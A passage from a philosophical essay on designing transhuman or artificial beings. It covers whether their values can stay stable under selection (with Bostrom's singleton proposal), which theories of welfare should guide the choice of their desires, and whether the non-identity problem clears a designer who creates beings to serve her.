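Values can also last even if the people who hold them don't reproduce. One commenter in the thread offered the near-disappearance of the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, as proof that fitness matters to ethics. Another replied, citing Wikipedia, that the Shakers had kept going by adopting children until the state took over adoption, and that four were left. A designer who can build each new transhuman from the original design would have an even more reliable source of new members than adoption.

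The designer also doesn't need perfect stability. Lehmann and Rousset (2019) call a population uninvadable when every deviating mutant goes extinct, but the designer only has to deal with the variants that will appear in the period she cares about.

### Bostrom on unchecked selection

Little might be lost if a slightly greedier type replaced the original, but Bostrom is worried about rivals that lack everything we value. He imagines uploads that hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and eventually their deciding. An upload that keeps doing these things itself loses out to more efficient competitors. The world could fill up with clever, productive systems and contain no conscious beings. In another scenario the workers remain conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work, because jokes, friendship and music no longer help anyone to reproduce.

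Bostrom is arguing against the belief that evolution will keep improving things because it has done so until now, and does not claim that either outcome will happen. Humans enjoy many things that do not increase their fitness, but he thinks this may be temporary, because our desires have not yet adapted to contraception and welfare payments. Art and play might survive because they advertise a being's qualities, as a peacock's tail advertises his health. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this, because advanced beings may reproduce without sex, and an inspector could check their qualities using fewer resources than they would need to display them.

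A type can lose this competition without dying out. Suppose the originals increase by 2% in each generation and the rivals by about 3%. If there is room for everyone, after 1,000 generations the originals will be about 400 million times as numerous, but they will be only half a per cent of the population. Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because the rivals would use resources that the originals could have put to better use. That seems right if the rivals aren't conscious, but if they are just greedier people who enjoy their lives, most of the value is still there.

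The designer could try to stop rival types from appearing. Checking every copy against the original would catch copying errors, but beings that learn and improve themselves may change in ways nobody predicted. Bostrom thinks that preventing this might require a completely static society, which he finds undesirable in itself. He prefers to change which types do best, by taxing behaviour that threatens the valued types and subsidising those types. When the rivals' advantage is small, the tax can be small too. If it reduces their offspring by 1%, their growth relative to the originals falls from 1.01 to 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, and they stop gaining.

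A society that adopts such a policy may fall behind one that doesn't. If the policy reduces its growth by 1% per generation, the table applies again, with whole societies in place of types. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce.

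Bostrom himself raises the most serious objection, that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. A singleton devoted to preserving the transhumans' values would also preserve any mistakes the designer had made in choosing them, such as giving the transhumans slightly too little concern for strangers.

Enforcement could also have side effects. Robin Hanson's *The Past and Future of Good and Evil* argues that early human foragers had norms of helping and sharing that held back violent competition, but that natural selection mostly favoured people who were good at evading those norms. A tax on undesirable types might likewise favour those best at hiding what they are.

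A singleton might not be necessary. Bostrom considers a struggle in which beings can commit permanently to alliances, so that some who still value music and friendship end up safely on the winning side. He thinks this route is wasteful and risky, and that the winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argued that good values may be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. A commenter on the talk thought that the danger depends on whether defenders have the advantage in space warfare. If they do, a community could hold its territory and continue to make music while its neighbours outgrew it.

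### Whose fitness has to last?

The argument from stability is about the created beings' fitness, not the designer's. The table would be the same whether the transhumans were all descended from her clone or carried none of her genes. Her fitness can conflict with theirs, for example if she makes her servants sterile, or if transhumans whose values last for a million years take the land her grandchildren need. So the argument gives the designer no reason to maximise her own fitness, which is what the reader asked about.

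The argument is also no help in choosing among values that would last. Raiders who loved conquest might hold out against every rival, and so might people who helped anyone in need but stopped helping those who cheated them. If she already wants her transhumans to be kind, though, the argument gives her a practical reason to make sure they notice when someone is taking advantage of them.

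## What would it mean to choose values for the created being's welfare?

A designer who cared about her transhumans could try to give them the values that would make their own lives go best. With people who already exist, we usually start from what they want. A friend who loves sailing and hates gardening would rather spend a week on a boat than a week weeding. The designer can't start there, because a transhuman will want whatever she makes it want. She could create a sailor and give it a boat, or create a gardener and give it a flower bed. Each would be glad not to have the other's life, so she needs a theory of welfare to choose between them.

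Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of welfare into three kinds. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils their desires. On objective-list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The three usually have similar implications for humans. Someone with close friends and interesting work, for example, tends to enjoy and want both, and most lists would include them. But the theories can have very different implications for a being whose pleasures and desires someone else has chosen.

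### Pleasure

If welfare consists in pleasure, a designer could provide for a created being's welfare fairly easily. Petersen (2016), in *Is it good for them too?*, asks whether intelligent robots built for sex with humans could have good lives, and points out that what a creature enjoys depends on its nature. Cats enjoy catnip, for example, but humans don't. Evolution tied our pleasures to what helped our ancestors, but a designed being could enjoy almost anything. Petersen allows for some limits, since a well-designed robot might have to find damage at least partly painful.

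Under hedonism, the designer could serve a transhuman's welfare by making it feel bliss whenever it rains and settling it in a rainy place. It would be even better to make its own heartbeat trigger the bliss. Hedonism gives her no reason to make it kind instead of selfish, except that kindness may bring it more pleasure over its life.

Parfit denied that pleasure is a single kind of feeling. Quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that your child is happy don't feel alike. He thought they share the feature that we want them while we are having them, and he called the resulting theory preference-hedonism. On this theory, Freud was better off refusing painkillers near the end of his life, because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric.

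Under the same theory, the designer can spare a transhuman from pain either by preventing the sensation or by making a being that doesn't mind it. Parfit mentions drugs that seem to work in the second way, because people who take them report the same sensations as before but no longer dislike them.

She also has to be sure that the transhuman feels anything at all. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against treating a satisfied goal as happiness, and gives the example of a "paperclipper", an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Few people would call a universe full of paperclips wonderful because the machine had achieved its goal. An electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain" is an even clearer case. The post proposes valuing other minds only as far as they resemble ours, but a commenter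 replied that a species without humour could dismiss our jokes on the same grounds. Resemblance seems more useful as evidence that a being has feelings than as a measure of how much its feelings matter. A designer who departs a long way from the human pattern has less of that evidence.

### Getting what one wants

Many people also care about things they can't feel. A man may want his friends to be sincere, not just seem sincere. If they are secretly laughing at him, preference-hedonism implies that he is no worse off until he finds out, while a desire theorist can say that he is worse off already.

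On the simplest desire theory, fulfilling any of your desires makes your life go better. Parfit thought this was too broad. Suppose you meet a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly want her to recover. You never meet again, and she recovers without your knowing. It is hard to believe that her recovery makes your life go better. Parfit therefore considered a version, the Success Theory, that counts only desires about one's own life. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, objects that a fan's desire for her team to win isn't about her own life, yet the win seems good for her.

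The restriction does little to stop a designer who wants an easy success. On the simplest theory, she could make a transhuman that passionately wants the moon to stay in orbit, and on the Success Theory she could still make one that passionately wants to have two elbows.

The designer can't settle the matter by relying on the sailor's or the gardener's own opinion about which life is better, because whichever one she creates will approve of her choice. Parfit describes the same problem with choosing between staying home to read *King Lear* and going to a party, when he would regret neither. If the preferences he ends up with decide which evening is better, whichever one he chooses will be better. He suggests comparing how strong the preferences would be. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading the play is better. This comparison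 helps a person whose preferences are fixed, but a designer also controls how strong the preferences are, and can make the gardener twice as glad to be a gardener.

Heathwood takes this reasoning further by imagining a billionaire who offers to move you to a city you dislike, with friends and a career you don't want, and to give you a pill that will gradually make you want all of it. More of your desires would then be satisfied than in your present life. Heathwood accepts that you would be better off, but would decline the offer and doesn't think this is irrational. Most people would refuse because they are attached to the life they have. A transhuman that doesn't exist yet has no such attachments, so its designer doesn't have this reason to refuse.

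Parfit's best-known case against adding up satisfied desires involves an addictive drug. He imagines telling you that he is about to make your life go better, then injecting you with the drug. From then on, you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injection is neither pleasant nor painful, and the desire becomes painful only if you don't satisfy it within an hour. He gives you all the drug you will ever need. You always regret being an addict, but your desire to be free of the drug is much weaker than your desire for each injection. Over forty years, you satisfy about 14,600 very strong desires and fail to satisfy one much weaker one. If we add up the satisfied desires and subtract the frustrated one, Parfit has made your life much better.

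Parfit did not believe that the addictive injection had improved your life. He also did not think we could fix the sum of fulfilled desires by ignoring those a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony wants it to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, but agony is surely bad for him. Parfit's solution was to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Your global preference is not to be an addict, so on this view the injection makes your life worse.

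This solution helps less with a created being. You object to the addiction partly because you had other plans before the first injection. A transhuman has no earlier plans, and its designer can give it both the morning craving and a settled wish to be the kind of person who has that craving. All its global preferences would then support the addiction.

Heathwood doubts that the case works even for you. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if you want it while you are having it, so the injection must be pleasant. The drug is then much like a morning coffee that you love and never run out of, and a friend who introduces you to coffee doesn't harm you.

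That seems right about the injection, but a designer could choose a desire that is satisfied without the transhuman noticing. Suppose that every day it strongly wants to have an even number of hairs on its head. The designer has made sure that the number is always even, but the transhuman never finds out. Unlike coffee, the even number gives it no pleasure, and I can't see how it does the transhuman any good.

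### How many desires?

Even if the designer rules out desires like that one, she still has to decide how many desires to give. Being A has 10 equally strong desires, for things like a warm bed and regular meals, and satisfies all of them. Being B has 100 desires of the same strength, such as learning languages, climbing mountains and keeping a large circle of friends, and satisfies 60 of them. Being C is the same as A except that it has 990 more desires, all satisfied and all as trivial as the one about hairs.

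| Being | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied minus frustrated | Proportion satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| B | 60 | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| C | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100% |

B is better off than A, by 20 to 10, if we subtract frustrated desires from satisfied ones. A is better off if we compare the proportion of desires satisfied or the number frustrated, but these two measures are unsatisfactory as they stand. The first ranks a being that satisfies its only desire above one that satisfies 999 out of 1,000, and the second ranks a being that wants nothing equal to A.

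C comes first, or ties for first, on every measure. None of these measures gives the designer a reason to avoid trivial desires, so she needs some other reason to leave them out.

Subtraction also assumes that a frustrated desire is exactly as bad as a satisfied one is good. Ajantaival (2023), in *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, points out that "good minus bad" theories all depend on goods being able to offset bads. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that a theory of what is bad for people doesn't follow trivially from a theory of what is good for them. If a frustrated desire counts *w* times as much as a satisfied one, B's score is 60 − 40*w*, so a designer who thinks *w* is more than 1.25 should prefer A, which scores 10.

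Fehige (1998) goes further in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, arguing that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. Fehige calls this view antifrustrationism. It deals with C, because the 990 extra desires add no value. It also explains why the drug doesn't benefit you, since creating a desire and then satisfying it leaves you no better off than before.

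But antifrustrationism also implies that A's ten satisfied desires leave it no better off than a being with no desires. The designer would have no reason, for the transhuman's own sake, to create A, and some reason not to create B. Suppose a woman loves her husband, her work and her garden, and her only disappointment in eighty years was failing to get concert tickets. If only preferences matter, antifrustrationism implies that her life contains one bad thing and nothing good to outweigh it. Most of us would find that harder to believe than the claim that satisfied desires are sometimes worth having.

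Fehige assumes from the start that the value of a world depends only on preferences. In the preface to their collection *Preferences* (1998), Fehige and Wessels state their shared belief that welfare is "all about preferences", and acknowledge that some people now consider this unsound and old-fashioned. Someone who rejects this view can still accept part of antifrustrationism, and say that the even number of hairs is worthless but the woman's pleasure in her garden is good in itself.

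### Higher pleasures and worthwhile lives

Parfit gives two cases that suggest a person could want the wrong things. In the first, which he takes from John Rawls, a man spends his life counting the blades of grass on various lawns. He knows he could make great progress in a useful branch of mathematics, but he prefers to count grass. In the second, someone would most like to cause other people as much pain as possible without being detected. On the Success Theory, lives spent this way are the best for them if their preferences are fully informed.

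An objective-list theorist can disagree. Parfit suggests that the good things on such a list might include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and awareness of true beauty. The bad things might include deception, betrayal, loss of liberty and sadistic pleasure. A designer who accepted this list would have a reason besides ease of satisfaction to prefer some desires to others. She would make the transhuman curious and affectionate, and give it the talent to pursue its interests successfully.

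Petersen notes that it is hard to say what belongs on such a list, and harder to say why. The problem is worse for unfamiliar beings. If a transhuman is sterile and has no wish for children, is its life missing something, or does the list only reflect what is good for mammals? Petersen suspects that the human urges to form lasting bonds and gain status are just artefacts of our primate heritage. They may be, but a desire can be for something good even if its origin is undignified, as with curiosity, which probably helped our ancestors find food.

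John Stuart Mill hoped to rank pleasures without such a list. In *Utilitarianism* he claimed that the pleasures of the intellect, imagination and moral feelings are higher than those of mere sensation, and that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". He proposed asking people who have experienced both kinds which they prefer. He thought few humans would agree to become an animal in exchange for all the pleasures an animal can have.

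Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, replies that the result may depend on who takes the test. An artificial person designed to love laundry might experience both laundry and Shakespeare and prefer laundry, which would then be its higher pleasure. But Mill went by the majority of experienced judges, and Petersen thinks this makes the problem worse. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people who have tried both prefer opera to sorting buttons. A designer then creates 100 beings who try both and prefer sorting buttons. The vote is now 120 to 80 for sorting buttons, although nothing about opera has changed.

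A defender of Mill could say that the new beings have sat through operas without being able to appreciate them. That may well be true, but the new beings could say the same about humans and buttons. Mill's defender would then have to show that an opera has more in it to appreciate, whoever is listening. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the opera rather than anyone's preferences, so it relies on the objective list.

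Aristotle offers one way to justify part of a list. If reasoning distinguishes persons from other creatures, then a good life for a person must use that ability, and a person who never thinks is wasting it. Petersen has two replies. The first is that a designer could create beings with less ability to waste, such as affectionate robots with minds like a dog's. The second is that she could give clever beings work that uses their minds. His robots might write poetry for their partners and do rigorous research into human sexuality. The second reply seems better to me, because if reflection and knowledge are valuable, a being that can't have them wastes no ability but still lacks something valuable.

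### Is it good for you to be good?

The designer also has to know whether a moral life would be good for the transhuman itself. If virtue benefits whoever has it, she can make her transhumans generous for their own sake. If it doesn't, she may have to sacrifice some of their welfare to benefit everyone else.

Aristotle's argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics* begins with the same idea about distinctive abilities. Just as a good knife cuts well, a person with a good life does well what humans characteristically do. Humans live together and use reason to guide their feelings and actions. Doing this well means being brave when there is something worth defending, fair in dividing things up, and generous with friends. So the virtues are part of living well, not just a means to it. Aristotle adds that someone who gives reluctantly has not yet acquired the virtue of generosity, because a generous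 person enjoys giving.

Aristotle's argument depends on what the being is like. Humans need friends, and people who cheat everyone have trouble keeping them. A transhuman could be designed to be solitary, like an octopus, and have no need of friends. Its characteristic activities might give it little use for generosity, and then the argument would not show that generosity was good for it. If the designer makes it sociable, she has already done much to make virtue good for it.

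The designer can also make virtue pleasant. Petersen imagines an artificial person who takes great pleasure in making others happy and looks for chances to help as eagerly as we look for our favourite pleasures. If it gives half its dinner to a hungry neighbour, it may enjoy the giving more than it would have enjoyed the food, so virtue would require much less sacrifice from it than from most humans.

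Great sacrifice is harder to explain away. Suppose the same being dies at thirty while pulling two strangers out of a fire. A hedonist would say that it lost fifty years of pleasure for a few minutes of satisfaction. On an objective list that includes moral goodness, it gained something but lost fifty years of friendship, knowledge and further good deeds. Aristotle thought that a brave man loses more by dying than most people do, because he has so much to live for, but that he still chooses one noble act over many trivial ones. That may be the right choice, but it doesn't follow that it is the best one for him.

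The simplest desire theory strangely implies that if the being wanted above all to save the strangers, it made no sacrifice, because dying for them best fulfilled its desires. Heathwood mentions that Mark Overvold, working on this problem in 1980, restricted the theory to desires for things that can be the case only while the person exists. The strangers can be safe after their rescuer is dead, so the desire to save them doesn't count, and the rescue can be a loss to the rescuer.

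Willingness to make a sacrifice can still be good for a being when its neighbours are willing too, as in the earlier example of the accident that traps three transhumans and leaves a fourth outside. But suppose just one of the four is unwilling. When it is trapped, another transhuman dies to save it, and when it is outside, it lets the others die. All four benefit from their neighbours' willingness, but the unwilling one is the safest. It is never killed, while each of the others has a one in two chance of dying, up from one in four when all were willing.

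I think Aristotle is right about most of ordinary life, at least for sociable beings who enjoy one another's company, but wrong if he means that virtue always benefits whoever has it. A designer who cares only about her transhumans' welfare has good reason to make them friendly and fair. She has reason to make them willing to die for one another only if she gives that willingness to the whole community, or if it brings other benefits they couldn't get without it.

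### If the designer can't decide

A designer who finds all three theories partly convincing can combine them. Parfit ends by suggesting that perhaps pleasure in worthless things has no value, and neither does knowledge or love without pleasure, but it is good for someone to have knowledge, love and beauty while strongly wanting them. A human may need years of effort to come to want the right things, but a designer can build a transhuman that wants them from the start.

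Suppose she is choosing between the transhuman that loves rain, a driven scholar who is never content with her discoveries, and a cheerful scholar who enjoys the work whether or not it succeeds. She thinks the three theories would score them out of 10 roughly as follows.

| Design | Hedonism | Desire theory | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain-lover | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Driven scholar | 4 | 4 | 10 |
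| Cheerful scholar | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If she thinks each theory is equally likely to be true, and that a point means the same on all of them, the averages are 7, 6 and 8, so she should build the cheerful scholar. The scores are invented, and the assumption about points is a big one, since there is no agreed way to compare the value of an hour of bliss with that of a proof. But the cheerful scholar is a sensible choice even without precise averages, because it isn't a bad choice under any of the theories.

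This choice has drawbacks. If hedonism is true, the transhuman will be less happy than it could have been, and if the objective list is right, it may stop working shortly before it would have made a great discovery. Its interests also expose it to disappointment. A being that loves people will lose some of them, and antifrustrationists would count every loss against the designer without counting satisfied desires in her favor. She can reduce this problem by giving it desires that it can satisfy by trying, such as the desire to look for a proof instead of the desire to find one. But to remove every desire that could fail, she would have to remove its wish for its friends to live.

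She could also create several kinds of being. A commenter on *Morally valuable post-human futures?* suggests that people who are unsure which minds have the most valuable experiences could divide their resources between kinds. With enough material for 300 transhumans, she might make 100 of each of three designs. This protects her from getting everything wrong, but it also guarantees that some of the 300 will have worse lives than others she could have made instead. If the driven scholars are the ones with worse lives, it does little for them that she also made a hundred rain-lovers.

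The most cautious option is to create nobody until the theories are clearer. Petersen recommends caution if enough reasonable people still think that his robots would be wronged, since missing out on many happy beings would be a smaller mistake than making a new race of slaves. This supports waiting when a design might turn out badly. But if every theory the designer takes seriously implies that the cheerful scholar would have a good life, waiting means the world misses out on that life. The exception is if antifrustrationism is true, because then the scholar's welfare gives the designer no reason to hurry.

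## Can a being be wronged by the values it was created with?

Suppose the designer builds the driven scholar when she could have built the cheerful one. The driven scholar finds out and complains that it would have been happier with different values. The designer can answer that it wouldn't have been happier, because the cheerful scholar would have existed instead of it.

Her answer relies on the non-identity problem, which is the puzzle of how an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living. Applied to values, the argument goes as follows:

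1. If the designer had chosen other values, she would have made a different being, and this one would never have existed.
2. This being's life is worth living.
3. So her choice did not make this being worse off than it would otherwise have been.
4. An act wrongs someone only if it makes that person worse off.
5. So her choice did not wrong this being.

If we add that an act is wrong only when it wrongs somebody, and that nobody else is affected, she has done nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces this reasoning to an idea Parfit put as "what is bad must be bad for someone".

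The problem first came up with ordinary children. A couple who wait a few months to conceive will almost certainly have a different child, because a different egg and sperm will meet. Petersen finds the same puzzle in the fairy tale where the miller's daughter promises her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin. Without that promise she would never have married the king, so her first child would have been somebody else. If the child would rather live with Rumpelstiltskin than not live at all, the promise seems to hurt nobody. Petersen finds this hard to believe, but the same reasoning applies to an artificial person designed to love laundry, since there was nobody to harm before it had its desires.

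### A creator who makes less than the best

Adams (1972), in *Must God Create the Best?*, argued that a perfectly good God could create a world that is not the best possible without wronging anyone. The beings he left out can't be wronged, because they never exist. The beings he did create aren't wronged either, as long as they are not so miserable that they would be better off never having existed, and they could not have been happier and still been the same individuals.

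Adams imagines a creature objecting that God should have followed the stricter principle of never making anyone who could have been happier in some other world. If God could follow that principle only by making the best world, and the best world does not include this creature, then the creature would never have existed had God followed it. Likewise, if the driven scholar says that designers should always choose the happiest design, it is endorsing a principle under which it would never have been created.

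A creator might still show bad character by choosing inferior creatures. Adams replies that the choice could come from grace, a disposition to love that doesn't depend on how much the one loved deserves it. A gracious creator values what is good in a creature without worrying whether another would have been better.

Critics tested this with a couple who want a child with a severe intellectual disability, so that they can love it and help it flourish. Before conceiving, they take a drug that damages their reproductive cells. The child is happy on the whole, and they look after it devotedly. Adams agrees that the couple acted wrongly, but denies that they wronged the child. He suspects that people who think otherwise are confusing this case with one in which a fetus is injured, where the same child might have been born healthy.

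Adams also denies that the couple's mistake was to create a less excellent being than they could have. Nobody blames a man for breeding goldfish when he could have bred dogs, and Adams does not blame parents who refuse a drug that would give their child vastly superhuman intelligence. He proposes a narrower rule, that humans should not knowingly have offspring who are notably deficient in mental or physical capacity compared with normal human beings. He argues on religious grounds that because God has purposes for human life, people have no right to produce just any being whose existence would be pleasant, such as one with very little intelligence and a great talent for enjoying smells and tastes.

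That would count against the transhuman that loves rain, at least if it qualifies as human offspring. It works less well against a designer who makes a transhuman that cares only about the designer's family. This transhuman could be cleverer and stronger than anyone alive, so its capacities aren't deficient. Someone who doesn't share the theology also needs another reason to treat the normal human being as the standard.

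### The slave child

Grace is no defence for a designer who wants only to spread her genes, because she doesn't love what she makes. She is much more like the couple in Kavka (1982), *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, who sign a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man, as a slave, for $50,000. In the retelling in Kazez (2010), *The Ethics of Procreation*, they want the money for a yacht. The master is fairly enlightened, and the child grows up with a life worth living and doesn't wish he had never been born. If the couple had refused, they would have had a different child or none, so the five steps seem to clear them.

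Kavka thought the couple's conduct was outrageous. To explain why, he extended Kant's principle against treating people as mere means, so that it also forbids creating a rational being as a mere means. The couple wanted a child only for the money someone would pay for one.

The designer's case is much like that of Kavka's couple, with copies of her genes in place of the yacht. One test of whether someone is creating a being as a mere means is whether they would go ahead even if its life were going to be wretched. Even Kavka's couple might have hesitated in that case, but a designer who cares only about her fitness would go ahead if a wretched transhuman served her fitness equally well.

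The cases differ in two ways. First, the slave child has ordinary human desires, which slavery frustrates, whereas the transhuman may want to serve. Whether that excuses its designer is a large, separate question. Second, the couple conceive the child and then give him away, and the five steps apply only to the first act. Once the child exists, giving him away makes him worse off than keeping him would, and Kavka needs the binding contract so that we can't say this is the couple's only mistake. The designer doesn't need a second act, because the transhuman's values are enough to make it serve her. But if she later locks it up, it can complain as anyone else could.

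Kavka's principle depends heavily on motives. Suppose two designers make identical transhumans and treat them identically, one out of affection and the other to increase her own fitness. The principle condemns only the second designer, although the two transhumans have equally good lives. Many people would make a similar judgment about marriage. They would say that a man who marries a woman for her money has wronged her, even if he acts exactly as a loving husband would and she never finds out.

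A more serious limitation is that the principle restricts a designer's reasons for creating but does little to restrict which values she may choose. She could want copies of her genes and still satisfy it, as long as she also cared how the transhuman's life went. An affectionate designer could give her transhuman foolish values without violating it.

### Comparing outcomes

Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong without having a victim. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. Suppose the cheerful scholar's life would be worth 80 and the driven scholar's 60. Making the driven scholar is worse by 20, even though it makes nobody worse off. On this view the designer has made a bad choice, but the driven scholar still has no grounds to complain about it.

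The rule doesn't cover cases where the number of beings differs. Petersen observes that a designer may be able to make both a sculptor and a launderer, in which case the launderer doesn't replace anyone. If adding a worthwhile life were wrong whenever better lives were possible, humans would have to stop having children once a machine could make happier people.

Philosophers have proposed rules for populations of different sizes, but each has implications that are hard to accept:

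- Adding up welfare favours a thousand beings at 1, for a total of 1,000, over ten beings at 80, for a total of 800. Parfit called the large-scale version of this the repugnant conclusion.
- Averaging welfare forbids a happy child at 80 if everyone else is at 90. If everyone alive is in torment at −100, it also counts adding people at −90 as an improvement.
- A third rule counts only how far each life is above or below some critical level. If the level is 20, a hundred beings at 10 score −1,000 and ten beings at −50 score −700, so the rule prefers the ten whose lives are worse than nothing.

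These problems don't affect the choice between one cheerful scholar and one driven scholar, which Parfit's original rule handles well. But a designer who creates for her own fitness may not break the rule, because her transhuman could be as happy as any alternative, while everyone else might suffer. David Heyd describes someone who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child. Even if the burial affects which child they have, a neighbour's child may still step on the glass. In the same way, the neighbours can complain about a transhuman that steals from them, and its designer can't use the non-identity problem as a defence.

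### Wrongs that are not harms

James Woodward argued against the fourth step. In his example, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saves Smith's life but still wrongs him. So it seems an act can wrong someone by violating his rights, even if it doesn't leave him worse off.

David Velleman argues that children have a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that a child doesn't give up this right by being glad to have been born. If he is right, Kavka's child might have a right not to be made a slave, and a transhuman might have a right to values that give some weight to its own good.

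Parfit doubted that a violation of this kind matters if the person welcomes the result. A surgeon who cuts open an unconscious patient to save his life does not wrong him, because we can assume the patient would have consented. Smith's case also differs from the transhuman's because the airline could have respected Smith's rights by selling him a ticket, whereas the designer could respect the transhuman's supposed right only by not creating it. Smith's case refutes the fourth step as it stands, but not a weaker version that applies only when the person could not have existed if his rights had been respected.

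The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficulty. Suppose an enslaved couple who can't escape have a baby, knowing it will be a slave. If the baby has a right not to be born into slavery, its parents seem to have violated it, yet few of us would blame them. One reply is that the wrong in Kavka's case is exploitation, because his couple profit unfairly from their child and the enslaved couple don't. This explanation also fits the designer who creates for her own fitness, since she benefits while the transhuman bears the burden.

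Other philosophers look at the creator's attitude. According to David Wasserman, it matters whether a parent seriously considered how much the child would suffer and what would make its life worthwhile. So a designer might not wrong the driven scholar if she thought hard about its frustrations and judged that the work would be worth them, but she would wrong it if she never thought about them. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it allows a designer to knowingly choose the less happy scholar as long as she is thoughtful about it, and some people will think that choice is wrong.

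### Harm without comparison

Another way to reject the fourth step is to say that an act can harm and thereby wrong someone without making them worse off than they would have been. Seana Shiffrin defended this broader idea of harm in 1999. If someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head, it harms you, even if the gold more than makes up for the injury. She thinks we may injure people without their consent to save them from something worse, as when a rescuer breaks a drowning man's arm to pull him out, but not just to make them better off. Creating someone doesn't save them from anything, so the pains of their life look more like the injury from the gold bar.

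Elizabeth Harman similarly holds that causing someone pain, disease or disability harms them, even if it doesn't leave them worse off overall. The driven scholar would then have a complaint, because its designer built constant dissatisfaction into it.

One objection is that everyone suffers some pain, so on this account all parents harm their children. Shiffrin accepts that having children is less innocent than people suppose, but most of us would want an account that distinguishes the designer of the driven scholar from an ordinary mother. We could count only lives below some threshold, but it is hard to say where the threshold should be, particularly for nonhuman beings.

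Shiffrin's account also covers fewer values than it first appears to, and is most useful against values that hurt the being that has them. A transhuman's willingness to die for the designer's daughter is not painful, and the transhuman might never have to act on it. Unless the willingness itself is an injury, the designer has harmed the transhuman only if the emergency arises.

### Accepting that nobody is wronged

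David Boonin accepts the argument's conclusion for lives that are worth living. He thinks Kavka's case misleads us because it is so unusual. When a person is badly off, something has normally made them worse off, and we wrongly assume the same in Kavka's case.

The encyclopedia replies that philosophers have kept the distinction clearly in mind since Parfit and still think such choices are wrong. This isn't decisive, since two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal after we have measured them. But we have no check like measurement for our judgement about the slave child. Boonin's argument requires us to be more confident in the principle that a wrong must leave its victim worse off than in the judgement that the couple acted wrongly. Smith's airline ticket case is a reason to be less confident in that principle.

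Heyd goes further than Boonin. He thinks it makes no sense to compare existing with never existing, so even a life of misery can't be worse for someone than no life. On his view, creating a being with such a life is neither wrong nor permissible, because it falls outside ordinary ethics. If he is right, a designer could create a mind filled with terror for her own amusement without wronging it. That conclusion is very hard to accept, and the step about lives worth living was meant to avoid it.

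### When the same being would have existed anyway

Much of the argument depends on its first step, which says that other values would have meant a different being. A difference in values isn't enough to make that true, since a selfish man who becomes generous at forty is still the same man. The first step is true only if choosing other values would also have meant a different beginning. *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil* (Adams 1979) suggests that a person's identity depends on how they began, perhaps on the particular egg and sperm they came from.

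| What the designer does | Would the same being have existed otherwise? |
|---|---|
| Selects one embryo instead of another | No |
| Edits the only embryo the parents will use | Yes, if the person began as that embryo |
| Edits several embryos and implants the best | Probably not |
| Builds an artificial person to one design instead of another | Probably not |
| Changes the values of an existing mind | Yes |

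Suppose a couple have one embryo and would have implanted it anyway. They edit it so that their daughter will care less about her own interests. Without the edit, she would still have existed and would have cared more about them. If the edit has made her life worse, she has an ordinary complaint and the non-identity problem doesn't arise.

Robert Sparrow argued in 2022 that genome editing will rarely alter a child who would have been born anyway. Editing can fail or change the wrong part of the genome, so a clinic would probably edit several embryos, test them and choose which to implant. For example, a couple might have implanted embryo 4 without editing, but find that the edit worked best in embryo 7. The child from embryo 7 would then exist only because the couple decided to edit. Sparrow concludes that, for the foreseeable future, editing will mostly change who is born, so it won't benefit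 or harm the edited children. His argument depends on clinics working this way. If editing became reliable enough to use on a single chosen embryo, the child could complain that the edit had harmed her.

Editing one embryo might also fail to preserve identity if a person begins only when there is a mind. Petersen raises a similar doubt about robots, arguing that an artificial person is not its body. If it were, a robot programmed to be a launderer could have been a sculptor instead, and making it a launderer may have harmed it. But dismantling the blank body before anyone programmed it would then harm a person too, which Petersen finds absurd. The argument seems right for a robot that has never been switched on, and an embryo without a brain may be in much the same position.

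Wolf thinks, in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, that the problem relies on too narrow an idea of identity, and that the same child could have been born healthy or with a genetic impairment. This is most plausible for small differences. If two designs for a transhuman differ only in the setting for how readily it shares food, it is natural to say that the same transhuman could have been less generous. It is much less natural to say that the same being could have been either a poet or something like an octopus. A designer who changes only one setting therefore has a weaker defence than one who starts a new design from scratch.

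Melinda Roberts offers another way to defend the complaint, though it works better for parents than for designers. Before Kavka's couple sign, any particular child has a tiny chance of existing, whatever they decide. Suppose the chance is one in a million either way, and that the child's life would be worth 30 as a slave and 80 if free. His expected welfare is 30 millionths if they sign and 80 millionths if they have a child without signing, so signing gave him worse prospects. But a designer who builds to an exact specification may know that this transhuman will certainly exist if she chooses its design and certainly won't if she chooses another, so the two chances are not equal.

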